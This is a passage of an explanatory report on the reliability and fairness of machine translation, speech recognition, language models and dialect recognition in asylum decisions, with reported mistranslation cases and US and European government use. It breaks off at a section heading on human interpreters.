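# Reliability and fairness of AI language tools in asylum and immigration decisions

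## How asylum claims are decided and where language tools are used

Asylum is protection that a state gives to a person who would face persecution at home. To get it, a claimant (anyone who asks a state for asylum or another immigration status) has to explain to an official what happened and why going back is dangerous, usually in a language the official does not speak. Human translators and interpreters have long translated these accounts. Over the past decade, asylum authorities, border forces, lawyers and claimants have also begun using software to translate documents, interpret conversations, transcribe and summarise interviews, and estimate from a recording where a speaker comes from. The harm a software mistake can do depends on what the claimant has to prove and with what evidence.

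### Who counts as a refugee, and who has to prove it

The 1951 Refugee Convention, which most states have joined, defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who cannot safely rely on its protection because of a well-founded fear of persecution for one of five reasons: race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Poverty does not meet the definition, and war in general normally does not either. According to the psychologist Jane Herlihy in *Psychological evidence and asylum decision making*, the official deciding a claim must settle whether the account fits what is known about the country and whether to believe it. Lawyers call the second task credibility assessment.

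The claimant bears the burden of proof. Under the *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998) from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, the official shares the duty to find and weigh the facts, and need not be fully convinced of every one. If the claimant's story is generally coherent and plausible, they should get the benefit of the remaining doubt. The threshold for future risk is lower: persecution must be reasonably possible, not more likely than not. Courts in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain had all adopted some version of that test by 1998, but Britain has since made part of the process stricter. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, a claimant must first show that it is more likely than not that they have the characteristic they claim, such as a religion, and that they fear persecution for it. The lower test then applies only to the risk.

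In most other areas of law, a judge can check a person's account against other evidence, such as fingerprints, medical records or the testimony of other witnesses. Herlihy, Evans Cameron and Turner (2023), in *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination*, point out that an asylum official often has little except the claimant's testimony and general reports about the country. People flee without papers, officials struggle to authenticate the papers that do arrive, and ill-treatment may leave no mark on the body. Most decisions therefore depend on the claimant's credibility, which the official judges from words that have already passed through a translator, an interpreter or a machine.

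### From registration to appeal

Procedures differ between countries, but the order of steps is much the same. At registration, the authority records who the claimant is and where they come from. In Germany, the federal asylum office (BAMF) does this and also takes photographs and fingerprints. *Registration of the asylum application* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) lists four digital tools that the BAMF uses to check identity and origin. Two of them are language tools, one that transcribes names and one that tries to recognise a claimant's language or dialect. Britain holds a short screening interview at this point. The Herald reported in 2023 that a UNHCR audit of British screening had found records that were often incomplete or unreliable, and staff who routinely left central parts of the interview to the interpreter. Those records still go into the file as the claimant's first account.

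In many systems, the claimant next submits a written statement. In Canada, this is a questionnaire that asks for all the significant events behind the claim, and the tribunal later compares the claimant's oral testimony with it, as the refugee lawyer Hilary Evans Cameron explains in *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory* (2010). A statement written in the claimant's own language needs to be translated, along with any supporting letters, warrants or messages.

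The main interview comes next. According to Lenegan's *Regular procedure* (2026), the British Home Office supplies the interpreter, most of these interviews take place by video link, and the interpreter may join by audio only. In the United States, immigration courts provide an interpreter, but people who apply directly to the asylum office have had to bring their own since September 2023 (Wright, 2025, *U.S. Asylum Policy*).

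The interview produces a written record and, in Britain, usually an audio recording, which the Home Office must send to the claimant. A caseworker is an official who interviews the claimant or decides the claim at first instance, and different caseworkers may handle the two stages. A caseworker who decides the claim without having been at the interview has only the record to show what was said.

The caseworker then decides the claim. Lenegan notes that inconsistencies of detail are a common reason for refusal in Britain, and that the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found "significant or fail errors" in 42 per cent of the decisions it sampled from the year to May 2025. The Home Office wants at least 75 per cent of interviews and decisions to earn one of its two best quality scores. Its main asylum units had missed that target for more than two years when the borders inspectorate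 (ICIBI) published *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). UNHCR's *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026) examined 60 interviews and found that in 19 of them the full basis of the claim was still unclear at the end. A fair assessment of any new tool would compare it with this process, including its mistakes, rather than with a flawless interpreter and an attentive official.

A refused claimant can usually appeal. In Britain the deadline is 14 days, and the first tribunal can hear new evidence and make its own findings of fact. Judges there decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5 per cent of them. Further appeals deal only with points of law, so a wrong date will normally remain on the record if the first tribunal doesn't correct it.

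Language software can enter at every one of these steps, whether the authority brings it in or the claimant's side does.

| Step | What comes out of it | Language tool that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity, stated origin, a first short account | Name transcription, automatic dialect recognition, machine translation on a phone or tablet |
| Written statement | The first full account and its supporting documents | Machine translation, large language models |
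| Interview | Questions and answers in two languages | Speech recognition joined to machine translation |
| Written record | A transcript or summary | Speech recognition, large language models |
| Decision | A grant, or a refusal with reasons | Large language models that summarise the file or search country information |
| Appeal | New evidence, a hearing, a judgment | Machine translation of the refusal letter and of new evidence |

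### What the tools do

Current machine translation systems learn mostly from very large collections of sentences that people have already translated. They build a translation one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a continuation that is likely given the original and what they have already produced. Likely text tends to read smoothly, so a wrong translation often reads as well as a right one. In those cases, an official who cannot read the original sees no sign of the error.

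Speech recognition turns speech into writing in the same language. Engineers usually score it by word error rate, which is the number of words the software substitutes, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. This score does not separate harmless errors from material errors, which are language errors that change a fact on which an asylum claim can depend, such as who, when, where, how many or whether. Suppose a claimant says in English, "They did not arrest my brother in June", and the software drops "not". That is one error in eight words, a rate of 12.5 per cent. Writing "didn't" instead of "did not" would score worse, although it does not change the meaning.

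Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions. The same model can translate a letter, summarise an interview and answer questions about a case file. Any summary leaves things out, and a model can also add claims that the source does not support. The Home Office has tried such a model on interview transcripts.

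Automatic dialect recognition produces a guess about the speaker rather than a version of what they said. It learns from recordings that people have labelled by dialect, then uses a short speech sample to estimate a probability for each dialect on a fixed list. If the speaker's dialect is not on the list, the system still gives probabilities for the dialects that are. The BAMF has used a system of this kind, called DIAS, since 2017.

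All four kinds of tool do worse in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing software. A language can be low-resource even if many people speak it. Pashto has tens of millions of speakers but far less of this material than Dutch or Swedish. As a result, the software makes more mistakes, and there is less material for measuring them.

### Why small inconsistencies matter

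When officials cannot verify an asylum seeker's account with outside evidence, they can still check whether it is consistent. When researchers asked Swedish Migration Board staff how they judged truthfulness, the most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between accounts given on different occasions, as Herlihy and Turner recount in *Untested assumptions* (2015). In 1998, UNHCR advised that officials may weigh minor inconsistencies and forgotten dates but should not treat them as decisive.

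The rule is based on the assumption that honest people tell the same story twice. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested this on 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees in England. All had already received permission to stay through group programmes that didn't require a personal story, so they had no obvious motive to invent one. Herlihy interviewed each person twice, between three and 32 weeks apart, asking the same 15 questions about one traumatic and one non-traumatic event. The participants rated each detail as central or peripheral. The researchers then divided the number of details that differed in the second interview, including new information, by the number of pieces of information in the first.

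Every participant's account changed between interviews. On average, roughly one detail in three changed (a rate of 0.32), and individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. Peripheral details changed more than central ones, although that difference weakened in some of the statistical checks. Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between interviews were associated with more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70), while the others showed no such pattern. The researchers had not predicted this result and warned that it might be chance. If it holds, long delays make the most traumatised claimants look the least truthful. At the end of 2025, more than half of the 64,426 British cases awaiting a first decision had waited over six months.

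Two limits of the study matter for language tools. It had no group of people who were lying, so it shows that honest accounts vary but not how much invented ones do. Herlihy also worked through an interpreter, so the 0.32 includes any variation the interpreting added. One man's account of his treatment by military police changed from "we were slapped around" to "we were badly beaten". The researchers suggested a change of mood, but a different choice of English word could also explain it. Interpreting cannot be the whole explanation, though. An article from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies reports that Gulf War veterans, who needed no interpreter, filled in a checklist of 19 war experiences one month after coming home and again at two years, and 52 of the 59 changed at least one answer.

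Evans Cameron reviewed research on ordinary memory, leaving trauma aside. People are poor at remembering dates, names, exact words, how often something happened, how long it lasted and the order of events. In one survey, 28 per cent of people who reported an assault in the previous six months got its date wrong. Ten of 13 witnesses to a fatal shooting could not give the right month four to five months later. When people told a childhood memory again after two months, about 40 to 60 per cent of the second version was new. In several studies about a fifth of the second account contradicted the first, though others found few contradictions. She also cites experiments in which true and false accounts were equally consistent over time, apparently because liars try to remember what they said before. She writes as an advocate for claimants, and most of these studies used volunteers with nothing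 at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to an asylum interview, though the findings on which kinds of detail people misremember are harder to dispute.

Those are also the details that a language tool can change, such as a month, a number, a name or the word "not". A caseworker may find June in the English version of a claimant's statement and July in the English interview record. The claimant may have misremembered, lied, or said the same month both times to two different translators. The caseworker can't tell which from the English alone, so someone has to check the original words.

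### Two senses of fairness

Fairness has two meanings here. One is that errors fall equally on speakers of different languages. A tool can have a high average accuracy because it does well in Spanish and Arabic, yet do badly for the few hundred people who speak something else. Accuracy differed even among the languages that DIAS covered in August 2022. The German government put the share of correct results at around 80 per cent for Arabic dialects and about 73 per cent for Dari, one of the main languages of Afghanistan.

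The other meaning is procedural and concerns whether a person can know of, see and answer the evidence against them. When a language tool has been used, the claimant has to learn that software produced the text, obtain both the output and the original recording or document, and find somebody who reads both languages, all before the deadline. A claimant in the UK who receives the interview recording has part of what they need. But if the caseworker worked from an undisclosed machine summary, the claimant cannot tell from the recording what the summary left out.

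A tool can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other. German caseworkers are supposed to raise a contradictory DIAS result at the interview, which gives the claimant a chance to respond but does not correct the tool's unequal accuracy. A translation system that was equally good in every language would still be unfair in the second sense if nobody told the claimant it was being used. Because the burden of proof lies with the claimant, an unnoticed error usually counts against them.

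## Translating written statements and documents

Officials usually read a claimant's written statement and documents, from identity cards to threatening letters, in translation. The interview may come years later, when nobody remembers how the translation was made.

### Who translates and who answers for it

The claimant's side usually has to supply the translation. Documented (2025), a New York news site for immigrants, reported professional rates from about two cents a word to hundreds of dollars a page. A 2,000-word statement costs $40 at the lowest rate, but most people who have just fled can't afford the highest. Charities help, but demand is heavy. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) reports that requests for Afghan languages rose fourfold in 2022 at Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators. Governments also hire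 large translation companies. LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge all had contracts with US immigration agencies in 2023 and all advertised machine translation, but this doesn't show which documents, if any, were machine-translated.

Post-editing falls between human translation and the raw output of an app. The software drafts a translation, and a person who reads both languages checks it against the original and corrects it.

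| | Human translator | Machine draft corrected by a human | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cents a word to hundreds of dollars a page; free from a relative or volunteer | Usually less, because the client pays mainly for checking | Free or nearly free |
| Speed | A day or more for a long statement | Hours | Seconds |
| Who answers for the result | The translator who signs it | The editor, who signs for the machine's words as their own | In practice, the claimant |

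*AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) describes clients who ask for post-editing to save time and money but still expect the quality of a human translation. Post-editing depends on how well the editor compares the machine's draft with the original text. An editor in a hurry tends to read the English and fix whatever sounds odd, which misses the worst errors because they sound natural. Biel writes of an "illusion of quality" that encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Large language models may add to the problem because their prose is smoother. Biel cites a 2025 survey of 268 translators who used such models, half of whom found the drafts easier to revise than those of older machine translation. The drafts may have contained fewer errors, or the translators may have noticed fewer.

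In the United States, a person must vouch for each translation filed in an immigration case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immigration Benefit Requests; USCIS Filing Requirements; Biometric Requirements; Availability of Records* covers documents sent to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs the asylum offices. It requires a full English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate from that language into English. For immigration courts, the Code's *Translation of documents* requires the translator to sign a statement that they are competent and that the translation is accurate to the best of their abilities. The Justice Department's *Immigration Court Practice Manual* also requires the translator's address and telephone number.

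American rules do not require the person who certifies a translation to have a diploma, pass an exam or be independent of the claimant, and family members may certify. By contrast, the international standard for legal translation, ISO 20771, calls for formal qualifications and substantial experience. An American certificate is therefore weak evidence of quality, but it identifies a person whom an official or a judge can question.

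Software cannot certify its own competence to translate, and someone who reads only English cannot honestly certify it either. But the wording of the two rules doesn't forbid a machine draft, so a bilingual cousin who runs a letter through an app, checks every line and signs the certificate has complied. The certificate would look the same if the cousin had signed without checking. In June 2023 David Neal, then director of the immigration courts, warned judges that services like Google Translate were "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or sworn statements, and told them not to recommend such services for court filings (Browning, 2025, *The Automation of Deportation?*).

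Claimants can also fall outside the certification rule. It applies to documents in a foreign language, and a claimant who speaks into an app and copies the English onto the form may have no such document, so nobody can later compare the English with an original. The courts partly deal with this for sworn statements by requiring an interpreter to certify that a person who isn't fluent in English heard the text in a language they understand before signing. But the applicant's signature on any USCIS application certifies under penalty of perjury that the application and all its evidence are true, so a claimant with an unchecked machine translation is swearing to English they cannot read. In a British case, *AA v Secretary of State*, a letter translated with ChatGPT also became an issue.

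### The reported failures

Most of what the public knows about machine mistranslation of written asylum claims comes from news reports published in 2023, and most of those can be traced to one organisation, Respond Crisis Translation. It is a network of more than 2,500 translators who work with migrants. It doesn't use machine translation and campaigns against its use in asylum cases. Its translators are well placed to see failures, but a claimant whose app worked would have little reason to contact them, so their cases cannot show how common failures are.

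The best-documented case is that of a Brazilian man known by the pseudonym Carlos, who speaks Portuguese and cannot read. He spent six months in immigration detention in California before his release in May 2020. He told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that he had completed his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. Samara Zuza, the translator who later worked with him, said that the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state and had sentences reversed. According to Browning, who draws on a Guardian report, the app translated Belo Horizonte, his home city, as "beautiful horizon", and his account of what he had suffered ended "in the police I was slapped". The claimant, the translator and the wording of the form agree, so the errors are hard to doubt. Zuza thinks they caused his first attempts to get released to fail,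 but that is her inference.

Rest of World reported an Afghan case in which a Pashto-speaking woman told her interviewers that she had gone through a particular event alone. Her written statement seemed to mention other people with her, and a US judge refused her claim because of the discrepancy. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond, reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

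Other accounts differ on the details. In PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023), an anonymous translator said that the language was Dari and that a judge had refused the claim. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* attributes the refusal to "a US agency" and names USCIS as the alleged user of the tool, but the only report it lists, from Rest of World, mentions a court and doesn't identify who ran the software. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, posted in 2023, dates a similar refusal to the past year rather than to 2020 or earlier. There may have been two incidents, or one that people retold loosely. None of the accounts includes the decision, the original statement or the name of the tool. Mirkhail's account is moderate evidence that the error happened,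 because it is specific and plausible and she gave it under her own name after comparing the documents. It is weaker evidence about who was responsible. The woman's claim eventually succeeded after human translators intervened, according to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*.

An invented example shows how such an error becomes a contradiction. The claimant's translated statement reads, "We hid in the cellar until the soldiers left." The interview record reads, "I hid in the cellar alone until the soldiers left." Both sentences are good English, so to a caseworker who has only the English, the claimant seems to have removed a witness from her story. If the caseworker asks who else was in the cellar, the claimant will truthfully answer that nobody was, which may look like evasion.

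The evidence is thinner for a woman who fled domestic violence and referred to her father as "mi jefe". The software translated this as "my boss", and the authorities refused her claim, according to Ariel Koren, founder of Respond Crisis Translation, whose account Futurism relayed from the Guardian. The organization counts this among the cases that were later won. *Jefe* means boss, but in Mexico it sometimes means father, as a Princeton University page on asylum translation explains. The difference matters legally because a lawyer may be able to argue that a father's violence is persecution because of family membership or gender, which can amount to a particular social group, while a violent employer is much harder to connect to any of the five Convention reasons. But there is no date, document or named translator to support the claim that this word decided the case.

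The Haitian Creole examples mostly concern what the authorities told claimants. Futurism, again relaying the Guardian, described an FAQ page in CBP One, the US border agency's app, that appeared in Haitian Creole as a string of letters. Leila Lorenzo of Respond told PBS News Hour that her group had received reports of mistranslations in the app's Creole, which she blamed on relying solely on machine translation. Koren told Context that there had also been significant problems in Creole speakers' asylum cases, but the article gives no example. Readers who see a string of letters know that they have not received the information, but they may still miss a step because of it.

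According to Context, Koren said that one of the group's translators estimated that 40 per cent of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had problems because of machine translation. Rest of World quotes a Respond translator, Muhammed Yaseen, as saying that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40 per cent of asylum decisions to be wrong. The two figures probably have the same origin, but the first describes past cases and the second is a prediction. Neither comes with a count of cases, a definition of a problem or a comparison with human translators, so 40 per cent isn't an error rate. Measuring accuracy requires separate tests for each language, which a later section covers.

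All these failures date from 2023 or earlier. Machine translation has improved substantially since its early neural versions, as Biel acknowledges, and a current large language model given the whole statement may well infer from the surrounding sentences that "mi jefe" refers to a father. The cases still illustrate the kind of fact that a translation can change.

### How a small error changes a fact

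Dari and Pashto speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence, because the verb usually shows who acted. In Dari, *raftam* is "I went" and *raftem* is "we went", and in writing the two differ by one letter. English needs a stated subject, so the translator or the software has to supply one. If the letter is missing or illegible, the software picks whatever is likely, which may change the number of people in the story. In the past tense of Pashto verbs that take an object, the verb agrees with the object, so the only trace of "I" may be a short unstressed word. Dari also uses one word for "he" and "she", so the translator or the software has to guess the sex of an attacker or a relative from context. Respond Crisis Translation says every "I" in the Afghan woman's statement became "we". That suggests a consistent cause rather than one misread letter, but no account identifies the cause.

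Kinship terms are hard to translate because languages divide families differently. Dari has *kaka* for a father's brother and *mama* for a mother's brother, where English has only "uncle". A tool that copied *mama* into English unchanged would turn an uncle into a mother. In parts of southern Iran *kaka* means brother, so software that learned mainly from Iranian Persian could mistranslate the Dari word as "brother". This error is plausible because in 2023 Google Translate treated Dari as part of Persian, as Lorenzo pointed out on PBS News Hour. Yaseen told Rest of World that the tools he tested could not translate military ranks or the words for some relatives in Dari dialects. A mistranslated rank may make a former soldier whose claim depends on his service alongside US forces appear to contradict his own service papers.

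Dari makes a verb negative with a prefix that is a single letter in Dari script, as in *naraftam* ("I did not go"). Haitian Creole uses the short word *pa* for "not", but *pa m* means "mine". None of the cases above involved a lost negative, but it would be among the most damaging errors because it reverses the stated fact.

Dates need to be converted as well as translated. The Afghan solar calendar begins its year at the spring equinox and runs 621 or 622 years behind the Western one, depending on the time of year. The 20th of Jadi 1399, for example, was 9 January 2021. Software that converts the day and month correctly but always adds 621 to the year gives 9 January 2020. In a claimant's statement, this error would put an arrest a year too early, before the events that led to it. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Western one, so it can cause the same kind of error.

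Translations can get names wrong in two ways. Software may translate a name that it should have copied, as happened with Belo Horizonte. Context also reported that apps had turned names into months, without giving examples. This could happen in Dari, where Asad is both a common man's name and the month that runs from late July to late August. The spelling of a name may also vary between documents. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so one written name can become Mohammad, Muhammed or Mohamad. If three translators each choose a different defensible spelling, the file may seem to concern three people. A careful translator follows the spelling in the passport and notes the variants, but an app translating one document at a time cannot do this.

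### When officials use the software

Officials also use translation software to read material that claimants didn't write for them. In 2019 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on an internal USCIS manual that the International Refugee Assistance Project, a legal aid organisation, had obtained through a records request. In the manual, the agency told officers checking refugees' social media that the most efficient way to read foreign-language posts was to use "one of the many free online language translation services", and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate.

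The manual covered only the spouses and children of people who already had refugee status. In 2017, 1,679 of these relatives entered, about 3 per cent of refugee admissions. ProPublica could not establish whether officers used the same procedure elsewhere. USCIS said it would not refuse resettlement on the basis of social media alone.

ProPublica asked language professors to test automatic translation on casual posts. Google turned an Urdu line about getting plenty of spankings and plenty of love from one's parents into "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." It translated a satirical Persian question, "Whose child lives in America?", as "When will you taste America?" These results from 2019 software are weak evidence of translation quality now. A more lasting flaw was that USCIS left officers to decide when to request an expert, and an officer who can't read a post has little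 basis for that decision. The agency acknowledged in its manual that the tools might occasionally fail on dialect or colloquial language. In a draft review of a pilot vetting programme, it had concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient".

More recent information comes from the AI inventories that US agencies publish. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 uses in the January 2026 list from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of USCIS. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) examined the updated list released in July. The July list includes a live translation service, built with Microsoft Azure, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses in interviews. DHS classes the service as high-impact, a label for systems whose output can be a principal basis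 for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The service had been running since June 2025, although the January list described it as not yet in use.

The main inventory entry for written claims is Asylum Text Analytics, a tool that compares applications with each other. According to the blog Talking Politics Online (2023), USCIS announced it in August 2022 after signalling plans since at least 2019. DHS described it in its 2024 inventory as a system that scans the narrative sections of asylum forms for common language patterns to find "plagiarism-based fraud". In the current inventory, Alma, an immigration services company, found a "Sentence Similarity Model" that does much the same for humanitarian applications and appears to be the same tool or its successor. DHS says the model only highlights patterns and officers make the decisions.

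Models of this kind usually convert each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar wording or meaning. The software then compares the lists across many applications and flags the closest matches. There is a reasonable case for doing this, because an officer reading one file at a time would not notice that someone had sold the same invented story to fifty clients.

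Translation is one reason honest applications can match too. A volunteer who translates for many people from the same town will reuse phrases. An app tends to give similar English for similar sentences, and people who fled the same militia have similar things to report. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, warns that AI may be especially prone to error on immigration applications, since applicants may not be writing in their native language. He also objects that DHS uses the tool to find grounds for refusing asylum and not for granting it. In December 2024 the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) published a congressional letter asking how USCIS ensured that Asylum Text Analytics would not produce discriminatory outcomes. Neither Browning nor Alma gives a rate of false matches in describing the inventory, and without one it is impossible to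 say how much suspicion a match deserves.

Before USCIS refuses an application because of damaging information that the applicant doesn't know about, its rules normally require it to disclose the information and allow a reply. But if a match between two statements only makes an officer more sceptical at the interview, it may never become a stated reason for refusal. The applicant would then have no occasion to explain that the same volunteer or app had translated both.

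## Interpreting by machine at borders, in detention and in interviews

A claimant may talk to officials through machine interpreting on a phone or handheld device at the border, on arrest, in a detention centre or at a screening interview. Unless somebody records the speech, a second translator cannot go back to the original later, as they could with a written statement. If an official writes down the machine's output, those notes can become the first account in the file, and a caseworker may compare every later account with them.

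### From microphone to loudspeaker

Most translation apps convert speech to text, translate the text and read the translation aloud in a synthetic voice. Each stage receives only the output of the one before, so the translation software works from text alone, without the speaker's tone or any sign that noise interrupted the speech.

If a Dari speaker says *naraftam*, "I did not go", and the officer presses the talk button a moment late, the microphone may pick up only *raftam*, "I went". The software then transcribes and translates that word correctly, and the officer hears a clear English sentence that means the opposite of what the claimant said.

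Errors also accumulate. If a device recognises 95 sentences in 100 correctly, translates 95 in 100 correctly and pronounces 99 in 100 clearly, and the errors are independent, about 89 sentences in 100 come through without error. An exchange needs both a question and an answer, so only about 80 exchanges in 100 are free of error. In practice, errors cluster where accents are unfamiliar, rooms are noisy or languages are poorly covered, so one claimant may have no trouble while another loses half the conversation.

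Newer models translate speech directly, without first transcribing it. They can use intonation, which in many languages distinguishes a question from a statement, and developers can train them on languages that people speak but seldom write. However, their errors are harder to trace. If a three-stage system has kept its intermediate text, a bilingual lawyer can see whether recognition or translation went wrong. With a direct model, the lawyer has only the original audio and the translation, or only the translation if nobody recorded the speech. Some products also show a transcript, but the model may not have used it to produce the translation.

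### What American officers use

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, built its own app, CBP Translate, on Google's cloud translation service. Agents also use Google Translate itself. In 2024 Mark James, a CBP technology official, said agents use it with people entering and leaving the country to turn voice into text, text into voice and video into text, according to FedScoop's *For Customs and Border Protection, AI has been a ‘game-changer’*. Google Translate covered 133 languages in September 2023, when a company spokesperson told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an article the Taipei Times reprinted, that each met a high standard. Google added 110 more in 2024. Agents can now attempt conversations in more languages, but a language's inclusion is not evidence of how well the tool handles a frightened person speaking a rural dialect outdoors.

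Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people inside the country, has relied on telephone interpreters. In a fact sheet, ICE (2025) reported that it spent $4.5 million on professional interpreting, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, and that officers' use of the telephone line had risen 13 per cent. ICE had translated the forms that detainees must sign into eight languages, so speakers of other languages depend on a person or a machine to explain what they are signing.

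In August 2025 ICE dropped a five-week Spanish course for recruits, and officials told reporters that it had bought translation technology instead. The Intercept (2025) asked which technology and got no answer. It noted that Axon, which had a $5.1 million contract for body cameras with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), advertised voice translation in over 50 languages on its latest body camera. That November two DHS officials told NBC News that ICE had not bought the promised tools (*ICE has not yet purchased translation technology promised for new agents*, 2025). However, DHS's July 2026 inventory dates ICE's live translation service to June 2025. The officials may have meant a different product, but it is unclear from the public record what translation tools officers had when making arrests that autumn.

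DHS's *RFI for Mobile Language Translation Services (MLTS)* (2025) appeared on 3 December and gave companies five days to describe what they could offer. According to a summary of the request, ICE (2025) wanted an iPhone app to replace dial-in interpreters. The app would interpret speech offline in 25 languages, work in loud places and store no conversations. The request was market research and did not commit ICE to buy anything, though GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* reports $1.4 million in ICE's 2026 budget for adding AI to its mobile translation app.

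The summary gives a required accuracy of 85 per cent without defining accuracy. If it means that 85 sentences in 100 are right, an interview with 200 answers would contain about 30 wrong ones. If it means 85 words in 100, and errors are independent, nearly three-quarters of eight-word sentences would contain a wrong word, though many of those errors would be harmless. ICE also wanted its users to rate the translation quality at 3.8 stars out of 5 or better. An officer who doesn't speak the other language can judge whether the app is quick and the English fluent, but not whether the translation is correct.

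### Routine talk and talk that becomes evidence

When a machine mistranslates a request for water, food, directions or the time of the next bus, the error does little damage. People notice it within seconds and correct it, for example by pointing to a cup.

An officer has nothing to check an account of persecution against. In the United States, many people who arrive without permission must first pass a screening interview about whether they have a "credible fear" of persecution. *Lost in Translation in Immigration Detention* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) summarises an article by the law professors Kif Augustine-Adams and D. Carolina Núñez, who argue that some people may fail because the result depends on particular questions and terms that translation obscures. A translation error in the interview can end the claim or stay in the file for years.

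Many exchanges that seem routine can have serious consequences if they are mistranslated. A medical conversation is routine for the staff, but an error about an allergy may go unnoticed until it does harm. An officer may make small talk about where someone is heading and then record that the person came to work. In December 2024 DHS classed a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing as one that did not affect people's rights, partly because officers would not use it alone for vital material. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objected that officers would probably use it to explain rights and pass on deadlines, and a person who misses a deadline may lose a right. DHS's 2026 inventory lists what appears to be the same tool as high-impact.

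Two American traffic stops show how an ordinary question can have legal effect. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), which describes both, is by an interpreter who campaigns against this use of the technology, but courts ruled on both cases. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora, "Can I search the car?" The Spanish was "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered yes, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. A federal court threw out the evidence because the consent had not been clear enough. In Pennsylvania in 2018, a trooper passed a phone back and forth with a Spanish speaker. The app skipped some of the man's long answers and turned another into English that included "see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper had professionally translated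 consent forms in the car but did not use them. The state's courts threw out the evidence in that case too.

Both cases involve Spanish, one of the languages translation software covers best, though the software used is several years old. The Kansas error is more worrying for asylum because the Spanish was a normal sentence and the answer fitted it.

### What European authorities use and want to buy

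In 2025 Hungary's police were considering translation devices and asked other European countries what they used when returning people without a right to stay. The European Migration Network's *Use of tools to overcome language barriers* (2025) lists the answers of 24 countries. Eight said they used some kind of new technology. Germany said its federal government generally did not but some of its states did, and Latvia answered "Rather No than Yes". The other 14 said no, though Croatia had begun buying 216 handheld translators.

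| Country | Tools reported for return procedures | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Vasco V4 handheld translator in closed centres, DeepL, Google Translate | No conversations about asylum requests or medical matters on the handheld device |
| Estonia | Vasco handheld translators | Ordinary communication, not official proceedings |
| Germany (some states) | Vasco translators, DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT | Non-sensitive content |
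| Lithuania | Phone apps | Informal explanations; professionals translate formal documents |
| Luxembourg | Google Translate, DeepL | No specific rule |
| France | None | Software may assist an interpreter but not replace one |

Several governments thus distinguish between informal and formal use, but the uses they list include formal ones. Belgium also uses its tools to clarify earlier statements. Estonia uses its devices to collect basic data such as identity, and Latvia lists medical examinations among the uses that it says do not affect the procedure. Together, the German states ticked every activity on the list, including medical examinations. Luxembourg reasoned that the tools were allowed because nothing forbade them.

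The query did not cover asylum interviews, where rules are often stricter. Dutch law, for instance, requires any interpreters the immigration service uses to be sworn. But according to EuroMeSCo (2025), some EU states already use automatic transcription in the asylum process, and the EU's own agency wants its use to expand.

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) supports national asylum offices. Its *Call for Expression of Interest Tech4Asylum 2026* (2026) invited companies to demonstrate machine interpreting, translation and transcription to asylum authorities in Malta on 2 December 2026. One reason the agency gives is that interpreters are scarce and expensive. Another is the EU's new Pact on Migration and Asylum, which shortens the time for many decisions and makes audio recording of interviews compulsory. Someone then has to transcribe or summarise the recordings. The Pact also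 requires countries to share more information about claimants who have applied elsewhere, and the agency suggests that machine translation of old case files would help officials "clarify inconsistencies between procedures".

It could do that if an official uses the translation to work out where a discrepancy came from. It could also create discrepancies. An interview given through an interpreter in Greece, written up in Greek and machine-translated into German would have passed through three languages before a caseworker compared it with what the claimant said in Berlin.

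The call acknowledges the need for human oversight and for reducing bias. Its selection criteria cover relevance, usefulness to asylum authorities, clarity, innovation and whether the product suits a live demonstration. They don't include error rates or results in any language that claimants speak, and a mock-up shown in English was enough to qualify. Those tests could come later, since this was a trade event and not a procurement. But a demonstration in English gives an asylum office very little evidence of how well a product handles Tigrinya. The agenda in EUAA's *Tech4Asylum* also listed a session on "home-made solutions", including eTranslation, the European Commission's machine translation service.

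In 2026 Switzerland's migration office put out a tender for agencies to supply human interpreters to its asylum centres, particularly for medical appointments and meetings with social workers, the EUAA reports.

### How human interpreters do

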